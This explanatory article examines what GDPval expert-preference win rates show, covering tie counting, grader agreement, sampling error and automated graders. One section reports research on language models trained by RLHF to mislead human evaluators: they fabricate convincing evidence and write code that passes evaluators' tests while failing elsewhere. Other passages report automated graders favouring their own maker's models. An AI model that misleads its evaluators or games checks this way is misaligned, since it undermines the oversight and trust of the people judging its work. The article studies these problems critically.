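# What expert-preference win rates can and cannot show about real work

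## How experts compare AI work with human work, and how the win rate is computed

An expert-preference win rate is the share of comparisons in which a professional prefers an AI system's work to a human's without knowing which is which. The work compared is a deliverable, the finished product of a task, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or nursing care plan. AI companies publish win rates as evidence of how useful their models would be in ordinary jobs. The best-known figures come from GDPval, a set of test tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025. The name refers to gross domestic product, because OpenAI took the tasks from the industries that contribute most to the US economy.

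In September 2025, the best model on GDPval won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. By April 2026, the top figure had reached 84.9%. That number measures something narrower than the share of professional work that AI can now do as well as a professional. Following a task through the procedure shows why.

### From a request to a verdict

GDPval contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in nine sectors. OpenAI selected the occupations for their total wages and for how much of the work is done on a computer. They include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors, order clerks and concierges. *GDPval*, the paper that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that people from these occupations wrote the tasks. They were required to have at least four years of experience and had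 14 on average.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable. The task writers based both on work they had done in their careers. Before a task was accepted, a general reviewer checked that it followed the project's rules, and a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer then worked with the writer to improve the task until it was good enough. Tasks went through five human reviews on average. The writers estimated that a typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

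OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. This is the gold subset, and the win rates come from it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., ICLR 2026) reproduces a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, the "hale club", lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierge team books those stays. The concierge has to write a standard operating procedure, in PDF form, that sets out every step of a booking with screenshots and is "easy to follow, professionally branded, and suitable for both print and digital use". The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots. The team will use the finished document as its official reference, so that everyone enters reservations in the same way.

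OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the person who wrote the task also supplies the human deliverable. This single document is the human baseline. The AI model, in this case GPT-5, receives the same request and the same two files and has one attempt to produce its own PDF. It cannot ask the club questions or get feedback on a draft.

Another experienced professional from the same occupation then grades the work, using the request, the reference files and the two unlabeled PDFs. For the golf-club task, a careful grader would open the file of steps and check that each PDF includes all of them in the right order, that every screenshot sits beside the step it illustrates, and that a new colleague could make a booking from the document alone. The grader would also look at the layout and branding, which the request asks for. The grader then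 judges the AI deliverable to be better than the human one, as good as it, or worse, and writes a justification. This is called a blinded pairwise comparison, and in the gold subset each one took more than an hour on average. Most preference tests of AI involve far less care, and a rater may just glance at two chat replies and click.

The blinding is imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, and some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who spotted such a sign could have favoured the work or marked it down, so it is hard to say which way the results would shift.

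Professionals often disagree about the same pair, so a single verdict is unreliable. For their main results, the researchers ran each model three times on each request and gave each result to three graders. This produced nine comparisons per task and, over 220 tasks, 1,980 per model. The published rate is an average over all of these comparisons, so it doesn't show how a model's wins are distributed across tasks. A model at 50% might win every comparison on half of the tasks and lose every comparison on the rest, or it might win about half of the comparisons on every task. This difference matters to an employer, who could learn which tasks to hand over in the first case but would face roughly even odds on each new deliverable in the second.

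### Counting wins and ties

The verdicts allow ties, and much depends on what happens to them. Let W be the number of comparisons the AI deliverable wins, T the number of ties, L the number it loses, and N the total. Then:

- win rate = W / N
- win-or-tie rate = (W + T) / N

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, graders give a model 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses. This result can be reported honestly in three ways.

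| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as nothing (win rate) | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
| Ties count in full (win-or-tie rate) | (45 + 20) / 100 | 65% |

Experts prefer the AI's work less than half the time and the human's work only about a third of the time, and a newspaper could accurately report either figure. It could also report that the model equals or beats professionals in almost two thirds of cases, but it would be false to say that the model loses to them more often than it equals or beats them.

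The human professionals also have a win-or-tie rate. In the invented example it is 35 + 20, or 55%, so the AI and the professionals each "match or exceed" the other in more than half of the comparisons. A rate of 50% therefore marks equality only when each tie counts as half a win. If two equally good professionals competed and a fifth of their comparisons ended in ties, each would win 40% and have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. The ICLR presentation describes several models as above "the 50% parity line" in results that count ties in full. When ties are counted that way, a model can cross the line while losing more often than it wins.

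The figures can be far apart. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it put the win-or-tie rate at the top of the announcement and two other versions of the result in an appendix. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025); the last two follow from them by subtraction.

| Model | Clear wins | "No ties" | Wins or ties | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
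| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 37.1% | 38.8% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 67.6% | 74.1% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

OpenAI does not explain the "no ties" column. Counting each tie as half a win gives 37.2%, 60.4% and 67.1%, each within one percentage point of the published figure, so OpenAI probably either used a similar calculation or asked graders to choose a side.

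Ties account for much of the apparent speed of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 percentage points, with 14.3 from clear wins and 17.8 from ties. The improvement is real on any count, since graders preferred the human deliverable less than half as often as before. But more of that decline went to ties than to wins for the AI. It is not clear why ties became so much more common. The two deliverables may have become closer in quality, or graders may have chosen ties more readily.

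The choice of measure also affects the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by about 10 points on clear wins but only about 3 on wins or ties.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals" at well-specified knowledge work, and later that GPT-5.2 Thinking "beats or ties" them in 70.9% of comparisons. The first claim is defensible in the sense that the model won more comparisons than it lost, 49.8% against 29.1%. The other 21 points of the 70.9% were ties, so that figure overstates how often experts preferred the model's work.

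Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, charts the plain win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so a model can have a noticeably lower number there than in its maker's announcement. The label "win rate" can also be unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues define it in one appendix as how often graders rate the AI deliverable better than the human one, but the 39.0% they list there for GPT-5 is much closer to the 38.8% OpenAI later gave for the model's wins and ties combined than to the 35.5% it gave for clear wins. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

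### Order, distance and standards

A verdict ranks two deliverables. It does not show how much better one is than the other, or whether either meets any fixed standard of quality.

A win rate doesn't show how much worse the losing work was. Two models might each lose 15 comparisons in 100, one because its reports are slightly thinner than the human ones and the other because it invents figures in the accounts, and they would have the same rate. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of professionals to rate how bad GPT-5's deliverables were in a set of comparisons it had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Roughly another 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader disagreed with the original verdict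 and preferred the AI deliverable. The remainder, a little under half, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better.

Many of GPT-5's losses were narrow, so its low win rate understated how much of its work was usable. A small share of the losses would have been very damaging, but the win rate gives each of them the same weight as a loss for a dull slide deck. The exercise covered only deliverables that had lost, so it can't be used to estimate how many winning AI deliverables, or how many human ones, contained a serious fault. The results are also specific to GPT-5. Its successors lose far less often, but their higher win rates don't show whether their remaining losses are milder or more severe than GPT-5's.

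A deliverable can win a comparison without meeting the standard the job requires. Employers and clients want to know whether a document is good enough to send, file or act on, and seldom ask whether it is better than the one a particular colleague would have written. Suppose the golf club's system double-books a house unless the concierge first checks a second calendar, and both PDFs leave out this step. The clearer and better-looking PDF would win, but the club would still get double bookings. A deliverable can also lose and still be good enough for the job, as the "acceptable but subpar" ratings show.

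How much it means to beat the baseline depends on who produced it. About 10% of applicants got through the screening, and the researchers looked for people with a record of promotion and management responsibility, so a model that equals their work is probably matching better-than-average work for the occupation. Still, the baseline is one person's answer to each request, and another professional would have written a different document, perhaps a better or worse one. Having the same graders compare a second professional's deliverable with the first one's would show what a competent human scores on this scale, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no such comparison. Without it, the best available guide is the symmetry argument above, which implies that two equally good professionals should come out at 50% with ties split, and above 50% with ties counted in full.

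### The reported results

The first results, published in September 2025, covered seven models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. Claude did especially well on the look of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, had a rate of 12.5%.

GPT-5.2 followed in December with the figures above. The updated results in the ICLR 2026 presentation put the top model at roughly 74%, in line with GPT-5.2 Pro's 74.1%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March 2026 according to The Next Web (2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and included figures for two competitors.

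| Announced | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The overall rise is too large to be an accident of measurement, but small steps within it are less reliable. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is 1.9 points, equivalent to the verdicts on about four of 220 tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro, the version that OpenAI sells for the most demanding work, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5. Settings and tools also differ between releases. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at slightly higher reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before it answers) than GPT-5.2, and in the original experiments extra reasoning effort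 alone raised GPT-5's result by as much as 6.1 points. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. Part of the rise therefore comes from tools and settings rather than the model itself, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong, since customers also get the model together with its tools and settings.

The later announcements also leave out the breakdown of wins and ties that came with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5's 84.9% means that graders preferred the human deliverable in 15.1% of comparisons, but how the rest divides between wins and ties is unknown. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, it clearly won about 64% of comparisons; if it tied as rarely as GPT-5, it clearly won more than 81%.

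The series stops after April 2026, at least in OpenAI's launch announcements. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 9 July, replaces the win-or-tie rate against professionals with a score on GDPval-AA, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that uses the same 220 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, the firm gives each model web browsing and command-line access, has the deliverables compared blind in pairs, and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. A rating has no meaning by itself, but the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match.

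| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo), July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,759.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,747.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 |

On the usual chess scale, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half. GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 would then mean an expected score of about 81% in a direct contest, a big step for a model released less than three months later. The 12-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is almost negligible. But OpenAI's table has no rating for the human professionals, so there is no way to convert these ratings into win rates against them, or to work out how much the extra Elo points would add to GPT-5.5's 84.9%.

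There is a good technical reason for such a change. The win-or-tie rate cannot go above 100%, so if the human baseline stays the same, a measure at 85% has little room left to tell strong models apart. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. However, the win rate would then no longer compare models with professionals.

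OpenAI launched its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, but the announcement did not include a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). The widely quoted 84.9% is therefore the score for GPT-5.5, which has at least two stronger successors. Current models would very likely do better against the same baseline, but nobody can tell from the published numbers how much better.

### Why OpenAI measures preferences

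Patwardhan and colleagues give two main reasons for building GDPval as they did. The first is that a direct test can measure what a model can produce as soon as the model is available. Economists usually study a technology's effects through adoption rates, patterns of use and growth in output, which take longer to appear. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to reorganise and rules and habits had to change. For most of that time, economists could learn little from the statistics about what the technology could do.

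The argument is sound but limited. The test gives early results because it leaves out everything that makes adoption slow, and for the same reason it can't show when a tool will affect output. If a firm takes five years to reorganise around a new tool, the tool could have a high win rate in the first year and no visible effect on output until the sixth. The researchers themselves distinguish capability from adoption and write that the results should not inform decisions about hiring, firing or pay.

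Their other reason is that professional work, unlike a mathematics exam, has no answer key that a computer can mark against. One standard operating procedure for a golf club can be better than another, but none is the correct one, and graders who compare them consider structure, style, format and relevance as well as accuracy. OpenAI's earlier tests of practical skill mostly stayed close to software and machine learning, where running the program checks much of the work. To cover nurses, lawyers and film editors in one benchmark, the researchers needed a form of marking that works for both a care plan and a video, so they asked people from each occupation which of two deliverables was better. Managers and clients judge such work in a similar way, by forming a view of the whole.

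The main alternative is a rubric score, which is the share of requirements, written in advance, that a deliverable meets. The grader checks each deliverable against the list without comparing it to another. A rubric for the golf-club procedure might have ten requirements, including that the file is a PDF, that it contains every step from the reference document, and that each step has its screenshot. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, as these invented results show.

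| AI deliverable meets | Human deliverable meets | AI's rubric score | Likely verdict in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% | Loss |
| 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 80% | Win |
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 40% | Win |

The same AI document loses in the first row and wins in the second because the human document it is compared with changed. In the third row, the AI wins with a procedure that omits most of what the club asked for. A rubric score would reveal that omission, and it would also show the size of a difference, such as 40% against 80%. An organisation can turn the score into a standard by requiring nine items out of ten or by making certain items compulsory. The score also doesn't depend on the quality of a human baseline, because it doesn't need one.

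Rubrics have their own weakness because their writers must think of everything beforehand. If a screenshot in the finished PDF exposes a real member's home address and no rubric item covers privacy, the score does not change, whereas a preference grader who notices can mark the document down. A deliverable can also satisfy every item and still be confusing to read. Someone must also decide how much each item is worth, because simply counting items treats a missing logo the same as a missing step. Preference grading leaves all of this to the grader's judgement at the time, which makes it more flexible but harder to check.

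GDPval uses rubrics mainly to guide an automated grader, an AI model that predicts which of two deliverables a human expert would prefer. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and a second expert from the task's occupation reviewed them. A model then suggested refinements, which a rubric writer checked. OpenAI considers the automated grader less reliable than expert graders and does not use it to replace them. The grader reads the rubric, the request, the reference files and both deliverables, then picks the better deliverable. Its output is a preference, like an expert's, and not a count of how many requirements each deliverable met.

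## Who the graders are, how often they agree, and what they can miss

To grade GDPval's deliverables, OpenAI recruited professionals from each occupation in addition to the task writers. Patwardhan and colleagues required experts who joined the project to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The experts' listed former employers include Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice. The paper gives no separate figures for the graders' experience, so the average of 14 years describes the task writers and may not hold for the graders.

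OpenAI chose and paid the graders, and it also built several of the models they judged. This is less of a worry because, in the first results, the graders ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, above all of OpenAI's.

### How the blinding could fail

A grader can favour a particular company only by recognising its model, for instance by its em dashes, but can skew a win rate against professionals just by telling which of the two deliverables is the AI's. Telling them apart was often easy in 2025. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. The squares disappeared when the researchers told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them, but 64% of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

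Graders may also have recognized the human deliverable because they had seen it before. The researchers measured review time only the first time a grader saw a question, which implies that some graders saw the same question more than once. The AI deliverable would have been new each time but the human one stayed the same, so a grader who noticed the repeated document could work out that a human wrote it.

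Graders who recognise AI work may score it lower because they fear for their profession, or higher because they are impressed that a machine could do it. A simple check would be to ask graders which deliverable they think came from the AI and see whether they guess better than chance. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such check.

### How often two graders agree

To measure inter-rater agreement, the researchers turned each verdict into a number H: 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders who judged the same pair, agreement is the expected value of

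1 − |H1 − H2|

| First grader | Second grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI better | AI better | 1 |
| AI better | Tie | 0.5 |
| AI better | Human better | 0 |
| Tie | Tie | 1 |

They averaged this over every pair of graders for a deliverable, and then over deliverables. The result was 70.8%.

Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time by chance, and more often if both leaned the same way. Suppose graders preferred the AI in a third of comparisons, never called a tie, and ignored the documents. They would still agree in (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 55.6%, of cases. The observed agreement of 70.8% is only about a third of the way from 55.6% to 100%.

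Statisticians usually correct agreement rates for chance with a measure such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Patwardhan and colleagues considered these less suitable because their scores are ordered, from loss through tie to win. That isn't a strong reason, since both measures have versions for ordered scores, and a corrected figure would have made it easier to compare models. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders agree more often by chance when most votes are losses. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of the time, so two graders who ignored the documents and voted randomly at that rate would agree in 78% of cases.

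The regrading of GPT-5's losses, in which 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5, supports the 70.8% figure for agreement between graders. GPT-5 had very few ties, so 70.8% agreement means that about 29.2% of grader pairs gave opposite verdicts. In half of those, or 14.6% of all pairs, the first grader preferred the human's work and the second preferred the AI's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the agreement rate implies that regrading would reverse about 24% of its losses (14.6 divided by 61), close to the 23% that the researchers found.

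### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose that one deliverable in every pair really is better, that graders never call a tie, and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.708 gives an e of about 0.178, so each grader would be wrong a little under 18% of the time.

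If a model's work were better than the professional's on every task, graders would recognise this in only 82.2% of comparisons, so the model would score 82.2%. A model whose work was worse on every task would still score 17.8%. For a model that is better on a share t of the tasks, the expected score is e + (1 − 2e) × t, where e is the graders' error rate of 17.8%.

| Share of tasks on which the AI's work is better | Expected score |
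|---|---|
| 0% | 17.8% |
| 25% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 66.1% |
| 100% | 82.2% |

Random mistakes pull every score towards 50% and shrink the gaps between models, so a true difference of 20 points would show up as 13. Averaging nine comparisons per task makes the score steadier, but the perfect model's score still settles at 82.2%. A majority vote among three graders would help more, because it would be wrong only if at least two of them were. This would happen in about 8% of cases, so the perfect model would score about 92%. OpenAI's published rate averages individual verdicts instead.

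Some reported results fall outside these limits. GPT-4o's 12.5% is below the floor of 17.8%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at 83.0% and 84.9%, are above the ceiling, so the assumptions must fail at the extremes. Some pairs are much easier to judge than others. If a model produces only half a spreadsheet, hardly any accountant will prefer it by mistake, so graders make fewer errors on very weak models than the average suggests.

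Ties probably explain most of the discrepancy at the top. The calculation leaves ties out, but the 84.9% counts each one as a full success. If GPT-5.5 tied in 21.1% of comparisons, as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, counting each tie as half a win would lower its score to 74.4%, well below the ceiling. The agreement figure also comes from 2025 models, and graders may agree more or less often about newer models' work.

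The formula therefore can't reliably convert a published rate into the true one. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. Unless graders share a bias, a model that scores well above 50% is probably ahead on a larger share of tasks than its score suggests, and one that scores well below 50% is probably behind on a larger share than its score suggests.

All of this assumes that graders who disagree can't both be right, but sometimes they can. One sales manager may want a two-page brief and another a full deck, and each may be right about what would work in their own company. If most disagreement is of this kind, an 80% rate needs no correction, because it describes how often professionals would prefer the AI's work. A firm also couldn't assume that its own managers will share the majority's taste. The agreement figure mixes mistakes with differences in taste, though the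 graders' written justifications could help separate them.

### How much the choice of tasks matters

Even perfect graders would leave some uncertainty, because 220 tasks are a small sample of professional work. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the one that a very large set of similar tasks would give. For a rate of 84.9% on 220 tasks it is

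√(0.849 × 0.151 / 220) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The standard error of 2.4 points treats all the comparisons on a task as a single observation. If OpenAI again collected nine comparisons per task, and they were all independent, there would be 1,980 observations and the standard error would fall to 0.8 points. The real value should be somewhere in between, because verdicts on the same task tend to be correlated. It could exceed 2.4 points only if results on different tasks were also correlated. That might happen if a few people grade most of an occupation's work, since one lenient grader could then raise the results on all five of its tasks.

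A 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side. With the larger standard error, GPT-5.5's range runs from roughly 80% to 90%. That is clearly above the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 scored in September 2025, but it isn't precise enough to show that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4, which scored 1.9 points lower. The standard error of a difference between two separate samples of this size is 3.5 points, or 1.2 on the most generous assumption. A 1.9-point gap could easily be chance with the first figure, and plausibly with the second. The gap between GPT-5.4 Pro (82.0%) and GPT-5.5 Pro (82.3%) in OpenAI's table could also be chance.

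The samples aren't really separate, though, because both models did the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and these lower both scores without affecting the difference. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking only at tasks on which the two models had different results. To keep the numbers simple, suppose each task has one result per model, and GPT-5.5 comes out four successes ahead, which is about the reported gap. There are many ways to get there:

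| Only GPT-5.5 succeeds | Only GPT-5.4 succeeds | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks | 8 tasks | 2.0 points |
| 4 tasks | 0 tasks | 0.9 points |

The first row looks like 20 tosses of a fair coin and shows nothing. The second is more suggestive, though four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight. OpenAI's results table gives only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which row is closer to the truth. A more sensitive test would have graders compare the two models' deliverables directly, instead of comparing each with the human one.

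### What an expert can find without redoing the work

So far we have assumed that graders make mistakes independently. If they all overlook the same false figure, though, they will agree and still be wrong, so high agreement does not prove accuracy. Adding more graders or tasks would not reveal a mistake they all share.

GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a question the first time they saw it, while the work itself takes a professional nearly seven hours. That is enough time to read both deliverables closely and check parts of them against the reference files, but not to redo the task. One of GDPval's accounting tasks is to prepare a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. An experienced accountant would quickly notice a missing category, a total that doesn't add up, or a profit that is far too high. But if the report left out one concert's hotel bill, the totals would still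 add up and the profit would look normal, so the accountant would find the omission only by tracing the costs back to the source files.

Graders can catch some errors by comparing the two deliverables. If the reports show different profits, at least one is wrong, and the grader knows where to look. Comparison doesn't reveal errors this way when both reports contain the same mistake, or when the task is open-ended enough that two correct answers would differ anyway. For example, a marketing plan can rest on an invented statistic without contradicting anything in the other plan.

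Missed errors can favour either side, because human and AI deliverables both contain errors. If graders overlook them equally often in both, the effect on the win rate may be small, but the rate becomes misleading when one side's errors are harder to see. The AI's errors may be harder to see because developers train language models partly on human approval, and a model can win approval by being right or by being wrong in ways that people don't notice.

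Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this suspicion on models that are long obsolete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works by having people judge a model's outputs, training a second model to predict their judgements, and then training the first model to score highly with the second. The researchers compared small language models before and after such training on two kinds of work. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and a simple automatic test replaced the second model in training.

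Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

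| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, signal built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Evaluators were as careful with programs after the model was trained as before, spending slightly more time and writing slightly more tests, but their usual checks no longer worked. Some faulty programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote but failed on cases nobody tried. In the reading task, the trained model contradicted itself less often in its arguments and made up more convincing evidence.

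Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that ordinary training produced this result. They found that the training code had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, and they estimated that nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages no longer contained the answer. The scoring model never saw the passage, so training could only teach the model to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human part of the study.

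Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. Many reviewers do lack that time, but this doesn't explain why the model also had to answer without the passage. The critics have the better case on whether this was standard training, but their objection doesn't change the fact that the evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were good enough.

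These rates can't be applied to GDPval, whose graders have more expertise, far more time and a second deliverable to compare. The narrower finding that people check where they expect errors, and do badly when the errors are elsewhere, does carry over. Professionals who have spent years correcting junior colleagues know the mistakes juniors make, but that knowledge may be less useful for checking AI work. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in both human and AI deliverables and counting how many the graders find. Patwardhan and colleagues did not run such a test.

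### When the grader is a model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many GDPval figures now come from automated graders. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between two humans on the same scale. This five-point gap in agreement can reflect a larger gap in error rates. Under the simple assumptions used above, if human graders are wrong in 18% of comparisons, the automated grader would be wrong in about 26%.

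Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not, for example, reach the internet, run programs in languages other than Python or interpret sounds other than speech.

The automated grader agreed less with humans when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Some decline was likely because strong work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and agreement between humans fell too. But the grader came closest to the human level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests a further problem with how it judges models from OpenAI, its own maker. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier evidence that models prefer their own writing. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, define this bias as a systematic tendency to favour or disfavour one's own outputs, and they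 criticise existing measures for confusing it with ability. The distinction matters because a good model may be right to rank its own work first.

GDPval-AA, the rating that replaced the human comparison in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, uses only automated graders. In the first version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone compared the deliverables, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Gemini ranked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 above all of Google's models, so any bias toward its own family wasn't strong enough to decide the top places. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini with a rotating panel of leading models. A panel reduces the effect of each member's individual bias, but not of a bias that the members share, such as one toward the way AI models write in general.

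The June version allows a rare comparison of automated and human graders. OpenAI's July table had no rating for the professionals, but in June Artificial Analysis had set human performance at 1,000 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,531. On the usual chess rating scale, a 531-point lead means an expected score of 95.5%, counting each tie as half a win. Human experts gave the same model 84.9% counting each tie as a full win, so its score would be no higher if ties counted as half. The automated graders were therefore at least ten percentage points more favourable to the AI than the human experts were.

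Automated graders may be biased towards AI work. They may also be more consistent than people, in which case their win rates would be pulled less strongly towards 50%. The model had different tools and settings in the two tests, and chess-style ratings can be unreliable when the gap is this large. The published figures don't show how much each of these factors matters, but someone who treats an automated rating as a substitute for expert opinion could easily overstate the AI's lead.

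Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its sampling and reset the scale in September. By late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the fixed point was an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The human mark of 1,000 belonged to the old scale, so subtracting it from these ratings doesn't show how far a model is above a professional. The order of the top three is also uncertain, since each rating has a margin of about 25 points. A ten-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51.4%.

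*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses automated verdicts to estimate how much valuable work AI systems produce per unit of energy. The researchers ran five models with publicly available weights on the 220 tasks and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare the results with human deliverables. A win or tie counted for the full value of the professional's time and a loss counted for nothing, so mistaking a loss for a win or tie, or the reverse, changed the total by the value of an entire task.

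To check the automated grader, experts judged 32 randomly chosen comparisons involving one of the models, GLM 5.2. They agreed with the grader on 23 of them (71.9%) about whether the AI had lost or had at least tied. That is close to the agreement between humans in GDPval, but the scales differ, because here a win and a tie count as the same verdict. With only 32 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, so the grader could be barely better than a coin flip or better than most humans. Two other models agreed with Gemini's exact verdicts in 74% and 77% of cases, which shows some consistency among automated graders but is little evidence that they are right.

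Zeinali and colleagues also had GLM 5.2 do every task twice, and the automated grader reached the same decision both times on 171 of the 220 tasks (77.7%). The model won or tied somewhat more than half of its comparisons, so the two decisions would have matched only about half the time if success did not depend on the task. Wins therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, which is useful to an employer deciding what to delegate. On more than a fifth of the tasks, however, a second attempt changed the outcome.

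When they replaced the professionals' unaided work with deliverables from experts who had used Claude, GLM 5.2 won or tied only about half as often. This may mean that people produce better work with AI, and that a model's lead over unaided professionals exaggerates its lead over the many who now use AI. But different people produced the two sets of deliverables, and a model did the grading. If automated graders favor the style of AI writing, GLM 5.2 would have had that advantage over the unaided experts but not over those who had used Claude. Human graders could settle the question, but the 32 comparisons are too few to do so.

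Artificial Analysis has since moved away from GDPval-AA. In June the test had the largest weight in the firm's overall index, at 20%, but the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it outside version 5.0. The largest knowledge-work test in that version is AA-Briefcase, which uses private tasks and combines pairwise comparisons with rubrics. For legal work, the firm runs a separate benchmark with Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Three automated graders mark each deliverable against a list of criteria, and a further check compares it with the source documents. A deliverable that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication gets no credit.

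## Whether graders reward presentation over correctness

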